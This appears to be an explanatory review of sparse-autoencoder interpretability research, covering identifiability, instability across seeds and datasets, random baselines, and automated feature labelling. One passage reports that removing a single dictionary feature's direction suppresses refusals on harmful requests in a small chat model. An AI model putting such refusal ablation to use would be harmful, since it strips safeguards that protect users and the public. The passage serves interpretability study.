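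Locatello and co-authors proved in 2019 that, without assumptions about the data and the method, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the factors behind unlabelled data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to sparse autoencoders, which can find the right concepts only if their built-in assumptions match how the network arranges those concepts.

Assuming that concepts vary independently does little to identify their directions. If the strengths of two independent concepts follow bell curves with the same spread, the activations form a round cloud when plotted. The cloud looks the same however the axes are turned, so any two perpendicular directions make an equally good pair of concepts. Sparse concepts are easier to identify. If only one of the two is usually present at a time, most activations lie along two lines, which show the concepts' directions.

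### When only one dictionary fits

Sparsity can therefore make concepts identifiable, but the conditions are strict. Squires and Ravikumar rederive a classic theorem about dictionaries in which at most s features are active at once. When its conditions hold, only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its features.

Every activation must be an exact weighted sum of concept vectors, and one concept can't change the direction in which the network stores another.

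The data must also include every combination of s concepts, at freely varying strengths. Language data can't literally meet this condition. With 100,000 concepts and ten active at a time, there are about 10⁴³ combinations. Many of them make no sense, and some are impossible, because a text can't be about a labrador without being about a dog.

The last condition is that in any group of 2s vectors, none is a weighted sum of the others. The group size is 2s because the condition has to rule out two different descriptions of one activation. If two sets of s features gave the same activation, subtracting one description from the other would leave up to 2s vectors that cancel out. The dictionary with separate vectors for "German", "legal" and "German legal text" fails this condition because the last vector is a scaled sum of the other two.

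Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual setup for sparse autoencoders is looser than the theorem requires and lacks its guarantee, although researchers can check a dictionary after training. The theorem also assumes that the activations are sparse sums of concept vectors, but a sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary even if they aren't.

### What each sparsity rule presupposes

Different sparse autoencoders make different assumptions about geometry. Hindupur and colleagues identify these assumptions by working out where in activation space a feature can be active. With the ReLU and JumpReLU rules, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stored "cool", "warm" and "hot" as three clusters in a row. Any flat boundary that puts "warm" on the active side also puts "cool" or "hot" there, so no single feature can pick out "warm" alone.

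TopK features compete for a fixed number of places, which makes the regions where each feature can be active more flexible. However, every activation gets the same number of features, no matter how complicated it is.

| Rule | What it presupposes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts that lie between others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many features | Concepts that need more than k features |

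Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data. In two dimensions, they made some clusters that a flat boundary could separate and others that it couldn't. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1 on separable clusters but never got above about 0.5 on inseparable ones. In another test, they made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

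The researchers then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that learns a set of landmark points and activates the features whose landmarks are closest to the input. It scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. It also did best on parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE also assumes something about concepts, namely that distance separates them, and it can split one concept into several. All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a real sentence can be German, legal and angry at once. The tests show that the choice of autoencoder affects which concepts appear, but not which choice suits a large language model.

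Smaller design choices also affect the dictionary. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that features that are active together are closer to perpendicular when the autoencoder's encoder is tightly constrained, while looser encoders let them overlap. The angle between two features therefore depends partly on the encoder, though a researcher might read it as a sign of how the network relates two concepts.

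### Hierarchies and opposites

Dorrell asks what the training objective alone implies, regardless of the encoder. One result is that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is also active, so it can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses.

The arithmetic resembles that of the German contract. Suppose the network stores "dog" along one axis and adds "labrador" along a perpendicular one. A labrador has the activation (1, 1), and any other dog has (1, 0). With a feature for each axis, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the labrador and 1 for the other dog. If the second feature points along the diagonal instead, the labrador's penalty falls to 1.41 and the other dog's stays at 1. The German contract needed an additional feature to achieve this reduction. Here two features are enough, because every text about labradors is also about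 dogs, so nothing lies at (0, 1). The "dog" feature is now off for labradors, although their activation along the network's own "dog" direction is still 1.

Dorrell checked an existing dictionary for GPT-2 Small against this kind of constraint. On web text like that used in its training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 features broke the rule. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, where the dictionary was no longer suited to the data. So if a dictionary contains no strict hierarchies, that is no evidence that the network lacks them, because they would be absent from the dictionary either way.

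Dorrell explains another oddity in the same way. Researchers had found features in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 that are active on 10 to 50% of inputs and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Each pair describes one quantity that varies in both directions, rather than two opposed concepts. A dictionary needs two features for this because standard features can't take negative values. The pairs disappear when the encoder can use negative numbers.

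### Concepts that curve

Some concepts form curved arrangements rather than single directions. Bhalla and colleagues found such arrangements in the language model Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours, with similar values next to each other. When they moved an activation gradually from a typical "Wednesday" to a typical "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the curve affects what the model does.

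A dictionary can represent such a curve compactly, with a few features that together span the space it lies in and are active all along it. Or it can use features that each cover one piece of the curve, like the clock features for "around 3" and "around 4". Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from known curved shapes and varied how many features could be active at once. With about four active features, the dictionary came closest to the compact form. With fewer, it split the shapes among unrelated groups of features, and with more, many redundant features were active at every point. On real models, they mostly found a mixture of compact and piecemeal descriptions.

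When a dictionary splits a curve across several features, researchers may still be able to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups in their artificial data by analysing which features tend to be active together and which tend not to be.

Curves are also a reason to expect different training runs to produce different dictionaries. A circle has no natural starting point for dividing it. One run might divide the hours of the day at one, two and three o'clock and another at half past each hour, and both would be accurate.

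### The same network with a different seed

Training a dictionary starts from random values, which are set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary only recorded categories that were already in the network, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem across three language models, two collections of text and several kinds of autoencoder. The older ReLU type was more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

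The figure of 30% overstates the disagreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others contributed little individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

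The unstable features also came partly from the network. Groups of them covered the same small regions of activation space in each run, and only the way they divided up those regions depended on the training run.

### The same network with different text

Kissane and co-authors changed the text instead. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), they trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each was trained on 400 million fragments of text, one from the Pile, a general collection that includes web text, and the other from a million conversations with chatbots.

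They compared the dictionaries on refusal, using the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work had shown that removing this direction makes chat models stop refusing. They measured how well a few features from each dictionary could rebuild the direction. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

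That one feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. Removing its direction suppressed refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly better than removing the contrastive direction. The closest feature in the Pile dictionary responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, and removing it was less effective. Harmful requests are rare in general text, so a dictionary with a limited number of features gains little by using one for them.

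The researchers also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A base-model dictionary trained on chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more for this purpose than the choice of model.

The study covers one small model, one kind of autoencoder and one training run per dictionary, so some of the difference could come from the random seed. It also evaluates the dictionaries against a direction people had chosen to look for. Even so, the refusal direction was in the same network throughout, and whether it appeared as a feature depended on the text the researchers ran through the network.

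### Random networks and random features

If a dictionary reveals what a network has learned, it should look very different for a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) tested this on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, while their settings were still random. The automated scores that researchers use to judge whether features are interpretable did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

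Even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers, and later layers scramble those lists without erasing the differences between them. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and a person or a language model can easily describe it. Such a feature reflects regularities in the text that any network would pass along, so a clear description is no evidence that training produced the category.

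A test with a known answer can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Using dictionaries, Karvonen and colleagues could reconstruct most of the Othello board from a trained network but almost none of it from an untrained one. A random network doesn't do the computation needed to work out who owns each square.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made part of the dictionary random instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, each dictionary vector could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. They then compared these with fully trained autoencoders on real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B:

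| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are too close for the measures to count as proof that a dictionary has found the network's concepts. But the close scores don't prove that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. Even the version with limited movement could learn a lot, because each vector could turn by up to 37°. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept. Turning it 37° towards the concept can raise the cosine of the angle between them from about 0 to about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction.

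The same paper includes a test on artificial data, where the correct concepts are known. Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 concept vectors in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation from about 20 of them. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variation in the data. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were common ones.

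These artificial data come close to meeting the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, since they are sparse sums of vectors and no small group of those vectors is redundant. The failures therefore show that even when a single correct dictionary exists, training may not find it, and the reconstruction score can be good anyway.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

Some of this instability is avoidable. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Fel and co-authors introduced in 2025, require each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the dictionary out of parts of the space that the network never uses, and separate runs produce more similar dictionaries.

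Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute much of the problem to the encoder, whose one-step estimates contain errors that distort the dictionary vectors during training. Their method removes the encoder. It searches for the best few features separately for each activation, re-estimates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. It also discourages features that are active together from becoming too similar.

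On 16 artificial datasets with known concepts, the method recovered the correct dictionary almost perfectly, even where ordinary autoencoders failed. On two image models and two language models, its dictionary vectors were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder, and its feature strengths were 35.9% more consistent. In the artificial data, consistency correlated strongly with correctness, at 0.90 for dictionary vectors and 0.99 for feature strengths.

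That correlation may not carry over to real networks. The artificial data were sparse sums of vectors, so a method that assumes sparse sums had a correct answer to find. Consistency alone proves little, since principal component analysis is also highly consistent but mixes concepts. Removing the encoder also brings back Bricken and colleagues' worry about thorough searches. A more consistent dictionary could describe the activations better but be a worse guide to what later layers can read.

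### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most direct argument that networks have a fixed set of concepts for dictionaries to find. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of "atomic" features and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer active features. An exact dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some inputs.

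They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort when the person mentions both, but mentioning a tree alone now takes two words, one for the pair and one to remove the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better across many situations.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a small dictionary should still recover the atoms most common in its training text, and larger ones should add rarer atoms. The theory can be tested by checking whether common features persist as dictionaries grow and recur when the text changes.

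They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for use in search. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features and counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, pairs of dictionaries shared 26–59% of their features. Principal components from the same collections usually shared about 1% and never more than 15%.

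The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return in very large dictionaries. As predicted, a feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest.

The apparent contradiction with Dorrell comes from the two studies' different objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes the total strength of the active features, so describing a labrador with two features always adds a larger penalty than using one. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, so using "dog" and "labrador" together adds no penalty as long as the limit is high enough. Whether a dictionary contains a hierarchy can thus depend on how the researchers measure sparsity.

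The results are good evidence that common features are not accidents of one training run, but weaker evidence that the features come from the network. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat. Dictionaries for a randomly initialised network would be a harder comparison, because features that reflect only the text would recur there too. An embedding model, which condenses a text into one activation, may also be more neatly organised internally than a chat model partway through a reply.

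### How far is it the network's own ontology?

The tests' results are more consistent than they first appear. Paulo and Belrose's 30% comes from a very large dictionary full of rare features, while Peng and colleagues' 70% comes from a small one with room only for common features. Common features also did best in the artificial data, and most of the features that failed to reappear were rare surface details. If a common feature recurs with new seeds, new text and larger dictionaries, and is missing from a random network, there is good reason to think it reflects something the network learned. None of these studies ran all four checks on the same features.

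The evidence that the boundaries between features come from the network is weaker. The sparsity rule or the seed can affect whether "labrador" is part of "dog" or separate from it, or where one stretch of a curve ends and the next begins. An ontology consists largely of such boundaries. Training other sparse autoencoders won't fully test them, because these methods all assume that activations are sparse sums and may produce the same boundaries for that reason.

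Rare features are the most likely to change with the seed or to be missing from a dictionary altogether. This is a problem for the main promise of inside-out research, that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for, because a concept unfamiliar to people may well be rare in the text they write. Dictionaries are currently fairly reliable for what is common in a network's activations, but not for the rest.

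## Does labelling the features bring human categories back?

A dictionary feature may be common and stable enough to reflect something the network learned, but it has only a number, such as 4,327, until it is labelled. The label comes from people, or from a language model that learned its words from people, so labelling could bring human categories back even though nobody supplied any during training.

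### How a feature gets its label

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and others soon did the same for dictionary features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of the process, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran a language model on 10 million fragments of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second language model 40 passages of 32 fragments each, highlighted the fragments where the feature was active, and asked for a short description of the pattern. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The second model described it as prepositions and verbs of movement or change that often indicate a return.

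This would cost about $200 for a million features, far less than paying people to read the passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still describes naming as the slowest stage, and the one where the work becomes less reliable.

One reason is the choice of passages. Researchers often use only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and Paulo and colleagues found that these tend to produce concise labels that fit the strongest cases but miss many of the weaker ones. Sampling passages evenly across the whole range of strengths can produce a label so broad that it hardly describes anything.

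### Testing a label on new text

To test a label, researchers give it to another language model, the scorer, together with passages that played no part in writing it. In the oldest test, called simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each fragment. The score is the correlation between the predictions, p, and the feature's real values, z:

r = Σ (z − mean z)(p − mean p) / √( Σ (z − mean z)² × Σ (p − mean p)² )

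A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. Suppose a feature is active on 4 of 24 fragments, always at strength 1, and the scorer picks 4 fragments and gets 3 of them right. The correlation is then 0.7.

Two cheaper tests ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some fragments marked and decides whether those fragments fit the label. One way to score the answers is:

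balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active cases accepted + share of inactive cases rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5. The 24 fragments in the example would give ½ × (3/4 + 19/20) = 0.85, so the same label can look fairly good or only passable depending on the formula used to score it.

Automatic labels can be very good when a direction stands for something people already have a word for. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) trained probes for known attributes of computer-generated faces, then had GPT-4.1 label the probes' directions without being told the attributes. Classifying new images with those labels gave an F1 score of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the attributes' true names. For features that a dictionary had learned from the same kind of faces, the best labelling method reached only 67.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Dictionary features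 may be noisier than probes, but they also seem harder to describe in a phrase.

A high score still needs a baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public directory of labelled features. The software that built the tests had put an average of 3.6 marks on each inactive example and 1.9 on each active one. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on the inactive examples, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the labels. On 500 new features, a similar rule that was not given that number scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

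The language models did not appear to be counting marks, so their scores were not necessarily inflated. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence that a label is right when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen therefore tried passages cut at random places, which removed the clues. Predictions based on the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels. The labels carried information, though much less than the usual scores suggest.

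Comparisons between dictionaries are also less reliable because the scores depend on how the features are labelled and tested. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did, on every test and in both language models. In simulation tests on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. The ten best-labelled features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid these differences between draws.

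### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also fit one collection of texts well and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT and looked for what those sentences had in common. One neuron seemed to respond to song titles in one collection, to events with dates in another, and to something else in a third. Each set of sentences looked coherent, so anyone who saw only one set would have had no reason to doubt the label. Annotators found about 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the collections. The researchers saw the same effect with directions that combined many neurons, and random directions looked just as meaningful.

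They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, since each collection covers only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows. A narrow slice can mislead. Suppose a sentence's score along some direction rises by one point if it contains a title and by one point if it contains a date. A collection of questions about music has many titles and few dates, so its top examples contain titles, while a collection about wars has the reverse, so its top examples contain dates. Neither collection has many sentences with both, which would score highest and might have revealed the pattern.

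Top examples can mislead even within one collection. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for unusually pale staining in tissue images that could be most active on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. Moderately strong examples gave better labels than the most extreme ones on real tissue and satellite images, but strong examples worked best on the generated faces, where such outliers are rare.

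Dictionary features should be less prone to the BERT illusion than neurons, because researchers train dictionaries to separate mixed responses. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether the features' labels still apply when the language changes. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and chose features of Google's Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Their labels, from Neuronpedia, described content rather than language or style.

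In a late layer of the network, these features missed a reworded English sentence 7.3% of the time. They missed the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average (25.6% in Latin letters and 34.6% in Cyrillic). One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The comparison with English is somewhat unfair, since Karne had selected features that worked on English, but the comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem.

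In a sample that Karne checked by hand, most of these labels were accurate for their features' top-activating examples. The features also follow meaning to some extent. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase activated overlapping sets of features, with an average overlap of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. But the feature labelled "Olympic athletes" has limits that the category lacks, since the category is the same in every alphabet.

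### Which features, and which words?

Researchers never look closely at most features in a large dictionary, so they have to choose which ones to examine. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), researchers had a language model describe the 100 features that scored highest on a measure of how consistently each responds to one kind of image. That is a sensible way to demonstrate a method, but it selects the features most likely to have a clear description, so a good average for those 100 is little evidence about the rest.

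The available words matter as well. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used dictionaries for CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. This makes it possible to compare a dictionary vector directly with a word:

label = the word in the vocabulary whose CLIP vector has the highest cosine similarity to the dictionary vector

The researchers chose names for the features from the 20,000 most frequent English words. Two features got the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the more exact name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with prominent bridges of the two kinds.

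Changing the vocabulary changed the label, but the dictionary vectors and the images that activated them were the same in all three cases. Someone who saw only the label "prague" would conclude that the network had a concept of the city.

Rao and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the images that activated each feature had something in common, and whether the name fitted. The raters tended to find features less coherent when they were far from every word in the vocabulary. Some features were coherent but badly named, perhaps because no single common word fitted them. A method that dropped every feature without a good name would discard these along with the incoherent ones.

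### Finding fins without being told about fins

Human categories have the most influence when researchers use them to judge the dictionary itself. The Othello and chess studies did this by checking features against a list of facts about the board. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) also judged its dictionary against human categories, using fish.

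Researchers wanted a method that could find biological traits nobody had catalogued. They recorded the activations of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, on 56,300 photographs of fish, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. No step used labels for heads, eyes or fins. They then used separate photographs, in which ten body parts had been outlined, to look for the one feature that best predicted each part.

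Nine of the ten parts had a feature that passed the threshold for a match. The measure of a match was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the patches showing a part rank above the others. The mean over the ten parts was 0.61, and common parts scored higher than rare ones.

The result is good evidence that training without labels can produce a feature for something biologists recognise, such as a dorsal fin. But biologists' labels determined which features anyone examined. The dictionaries in the study had 16,384 features, and the test covered at most ten of them. A feature that tracked a trait no biologist had described would not have raised the score.

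Stevens and colleagues are clear about this. They call the experiment a "controlled rediscovery" and present it as a check on an instrument, not as a new finding about fish. Testing an instrument on known cases before using it on unknown ones is reasonable, as with a thermometer in ice water. The trouble starts when the known cases also decide which instrument to build. On photographs of everyday scenes, the same researchers compared four methods by how many of 150 familiar categories, such as "person" and "toilet", each one recovered:

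| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Active features per activation | Categories recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.62 | 1 | 3% |
| Principal components | 0.35 | 256 | 8% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.46 | 64 | 42% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 0.70 | 6.5 | 45% |

A Matryoshka autoencoder learns several dictionaries nested inside one another, which pushes its first features towards general concepts. It recovered the most categories and had the largest reconstruction error, although it also used far fewer features than the standard type. The researchers used it for the fish. Choosing a method by how many categories it recovers means choosing it partly for its agreement with human categories, even before any features are labelled.

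The same habit can lead researchers to treat a disagreement with human categories as a fault. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the feature matched to that attribute responded to the change. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse, which the researchers took as a sign of lower interpretability. That may be right, but a larger dictionary might also have split one annotated attribute into several finer ones. Each would match the annotation less well but could still be a good category.

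### Labels based on what a feature does

All the labels so far describe the inputs that activate a feature. A feature also changes the network's output, and this effect can be quite different from what its inputs suggest. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition. It looks like a business feature from its inputs, but it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

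They tried two ways of labelling features by their effects. A language model finishes its calculation by turning an activation into a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. The cheaper method applies that last step to the dictionary vector alone:

scores = W_U × normalised dictionary vector

W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for each fragment. The feature most promotes the fragments with the highest scores and most suppresses those with the lowest, and another language model summarises these fragments as a label. The second method amplifies the feature while the model reads a few random passages, then lists the fragments whose scores change most.

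Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each kind of label on both the input and output sides of the feature. For the input side, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output side, they amplified the feature and two random features, one at a time, while the model continued open-ended prompts. A judge read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

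Labels based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them usually worked best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combined labels improved on the best single method by 6 to 10%. The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed the tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For 23, the effect-based label was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together.

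An effect-based label doesn't depend on having collected texts that activate the feature. The researchers showed this with "dead" features of Gemma 2, which had not been active on any text in Neuronpedia's collection. Using the features' effects as clues, they wrote new prompts that activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the network, but only 9% in another. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by a single fragment, so the result doesn't show that these features matter in ordinary writing.

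A feature's effects on the model's output can also correct a label that only describes what its inputs have in common. But the labels still rely on human vocabulary, because the evidence is a list of word fragments that a language model summarises. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect trouble with features that words don't express naturally, such as one that tracks position in a text.

### How much of a feature does its label leave out?

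Buzsáki wanted to measure the error of a name by comparing how well the named behaviour and the other neurons each predict a cell's firing. A similar calculation is possible for labels. The encoder calculates a feature's value exactly from the activation, so prediction from inside the network is perfect, and whatever the label fails to predict counts as its error:

unnamed share = 1 − r²

Here r is the simulation score, and r² is the share of the variation in the feature that the scorer's predictions account for after the best rescaling. In the example with 24 fragments, r was 0.7, so predictions based on the label accounted for 0.7² = 49% of the variation and left 51% unexplained.

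This is the same result as getting three fragments out of four right, though it sounds worse. In the example, the unnamed 51% consists of one fragment that the scorer missed and one that it picked wrongly, not a hidden concept. The label may have been too narrow, the scorer may have misread a good label, or the feature may have responded to noise. Somebody has to look at the mistakes to find out which. If the missed fragments have something in common, the label needs revising. If no revision captures the pattern, the feature may stand for something that people have no ready word for.

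This percentage depends on how the label is tested. Many of Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 fragments long and centred on the place where the feature is most active. Chen found that a rule predicting 1 for the middle fragment and 0 for all the others had an average correlation of 0.732. For a feature with exactly that score, the rule would account for 54% of the variation without using a label, which is more than the label in the example accounts for. On passages cut at random, a label with the average score of 0.331 would account for only 11% of the variation. Part of the remaining 89% would be due to the scorer, since Chen obtained the 0.331 with one inexpensive commercial model, but the part the label misses is clearly large.

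### Is a labelled feature a human category again?

One view is that labelling does bring human categories back, because people can use what the algorithm found only once it has a name, and the name comes from concepts they already had. Poeppel and Adolfi's "implementation sandwich", in which familiar ideas sit on both sides of the neural data, describes this quite well. Sharkey and colleagues raise the related concern that people interpret top-activating examples using their existing beliefs, and may see a familiar concept where the model is using an unfamiliar one.

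This view is most convincing about what happens after labelling. Suppose a safety auditor searches a directory of features for "deception", finds one with that label and uses it as a monitor. This is an outside-in search, and it is weaker than training a probe, which would at least require collecting examples of deception and checking the probe against them. The auditor has only a short phrase that a language model wrote after reading a few passages, perhaps all in English.

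The other view treats a label as a hypothesis about a feature that exists independently of it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend this attitude and complain that researchers have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. The bridge experiment supports the idea that a feature is separable from its label, because the group of images stayed the same when its name changed from "bridge" to "prague". So does the Serbian experiment, where Karne could show that "Olympic athletes" was too broad a label only because the label had no influence on when the feature was active.

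Probes lack this independence. When a rudeness probe disagrees with its labels, training counts the disagreement as the probe's error and moves the direction to reduce it. A dictionary feature stays where it is when its label doesn't match, and the label is counted as wrong. A mismatch between the network and the human category therefore remains visible, whereas training a probe removes as much of the mismatch as it can. Working inside-out keeps this advantage even after the features are labelled.

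The second view holds only if researchers keep the vector and its activations, test the label on texts that could prove it wrong, and change the label when it fails. It also applies only to a dictionary that already exists. If researchers picked the algorithm, the number of features or the layer because the results matched known categories, relabelling the features later will not undo that choice. The second view is therefore right about a single feature in a finished dictionary, but the first is closer to the truth about how people choose and use dictionaries.

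A practical test of a claim is whether it could still be made if every label were replaced by a number. "Feature 4,327 is active on the English sentence about the skier and inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic one" passes, because it rests on the activations. So does "removing this feature makes the model refuse less often", provided that someone defines refusals and counts them. "The model has a concept of Olympic athletes" fails, as does "this monitor detects deception", which needs evidence that the feature and the word cover the same cases.

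When the claim that one dictionary is more interpretable than another rests on label scores, it is about how well a particular language model can describe and recognise the features in words. It is easy to mistake this for a claim about the network's activations. Dictionaries for random networks can also score well on this measure. A claim that doesn't rely on labels may still depend on the seed or the sparsity rule.

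## Can a discovered concept be understood without an existing word for it?

Some dictionary features may lack a good label because nobody has a word for what they respond to. People can still learn such a pattern from examples. Chess coaches teach this way when they set a series of puzzles on one theme. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person.

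### Finding chess ideas without chess labels

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves, and the search explores where they lead and settles on a preferred line of play. Schut and colleagues reasoned that some concept might explain why AlphaZero prefers one line to another. They recorded the activations at each step of both lines and looked for a vector v such that, at every step:

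v · a⁺ ≥ v · a⁻

Here a⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and a⁻ the activation on the inferior one. The method excludes the zero vector, which satisfies the inequality trivially, and picks from the rest the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This leaves most entries at zero. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. The result is close to a contrastive direction, except that AlphaZero's own preferences determine which group each example goes in.

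Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions learned faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

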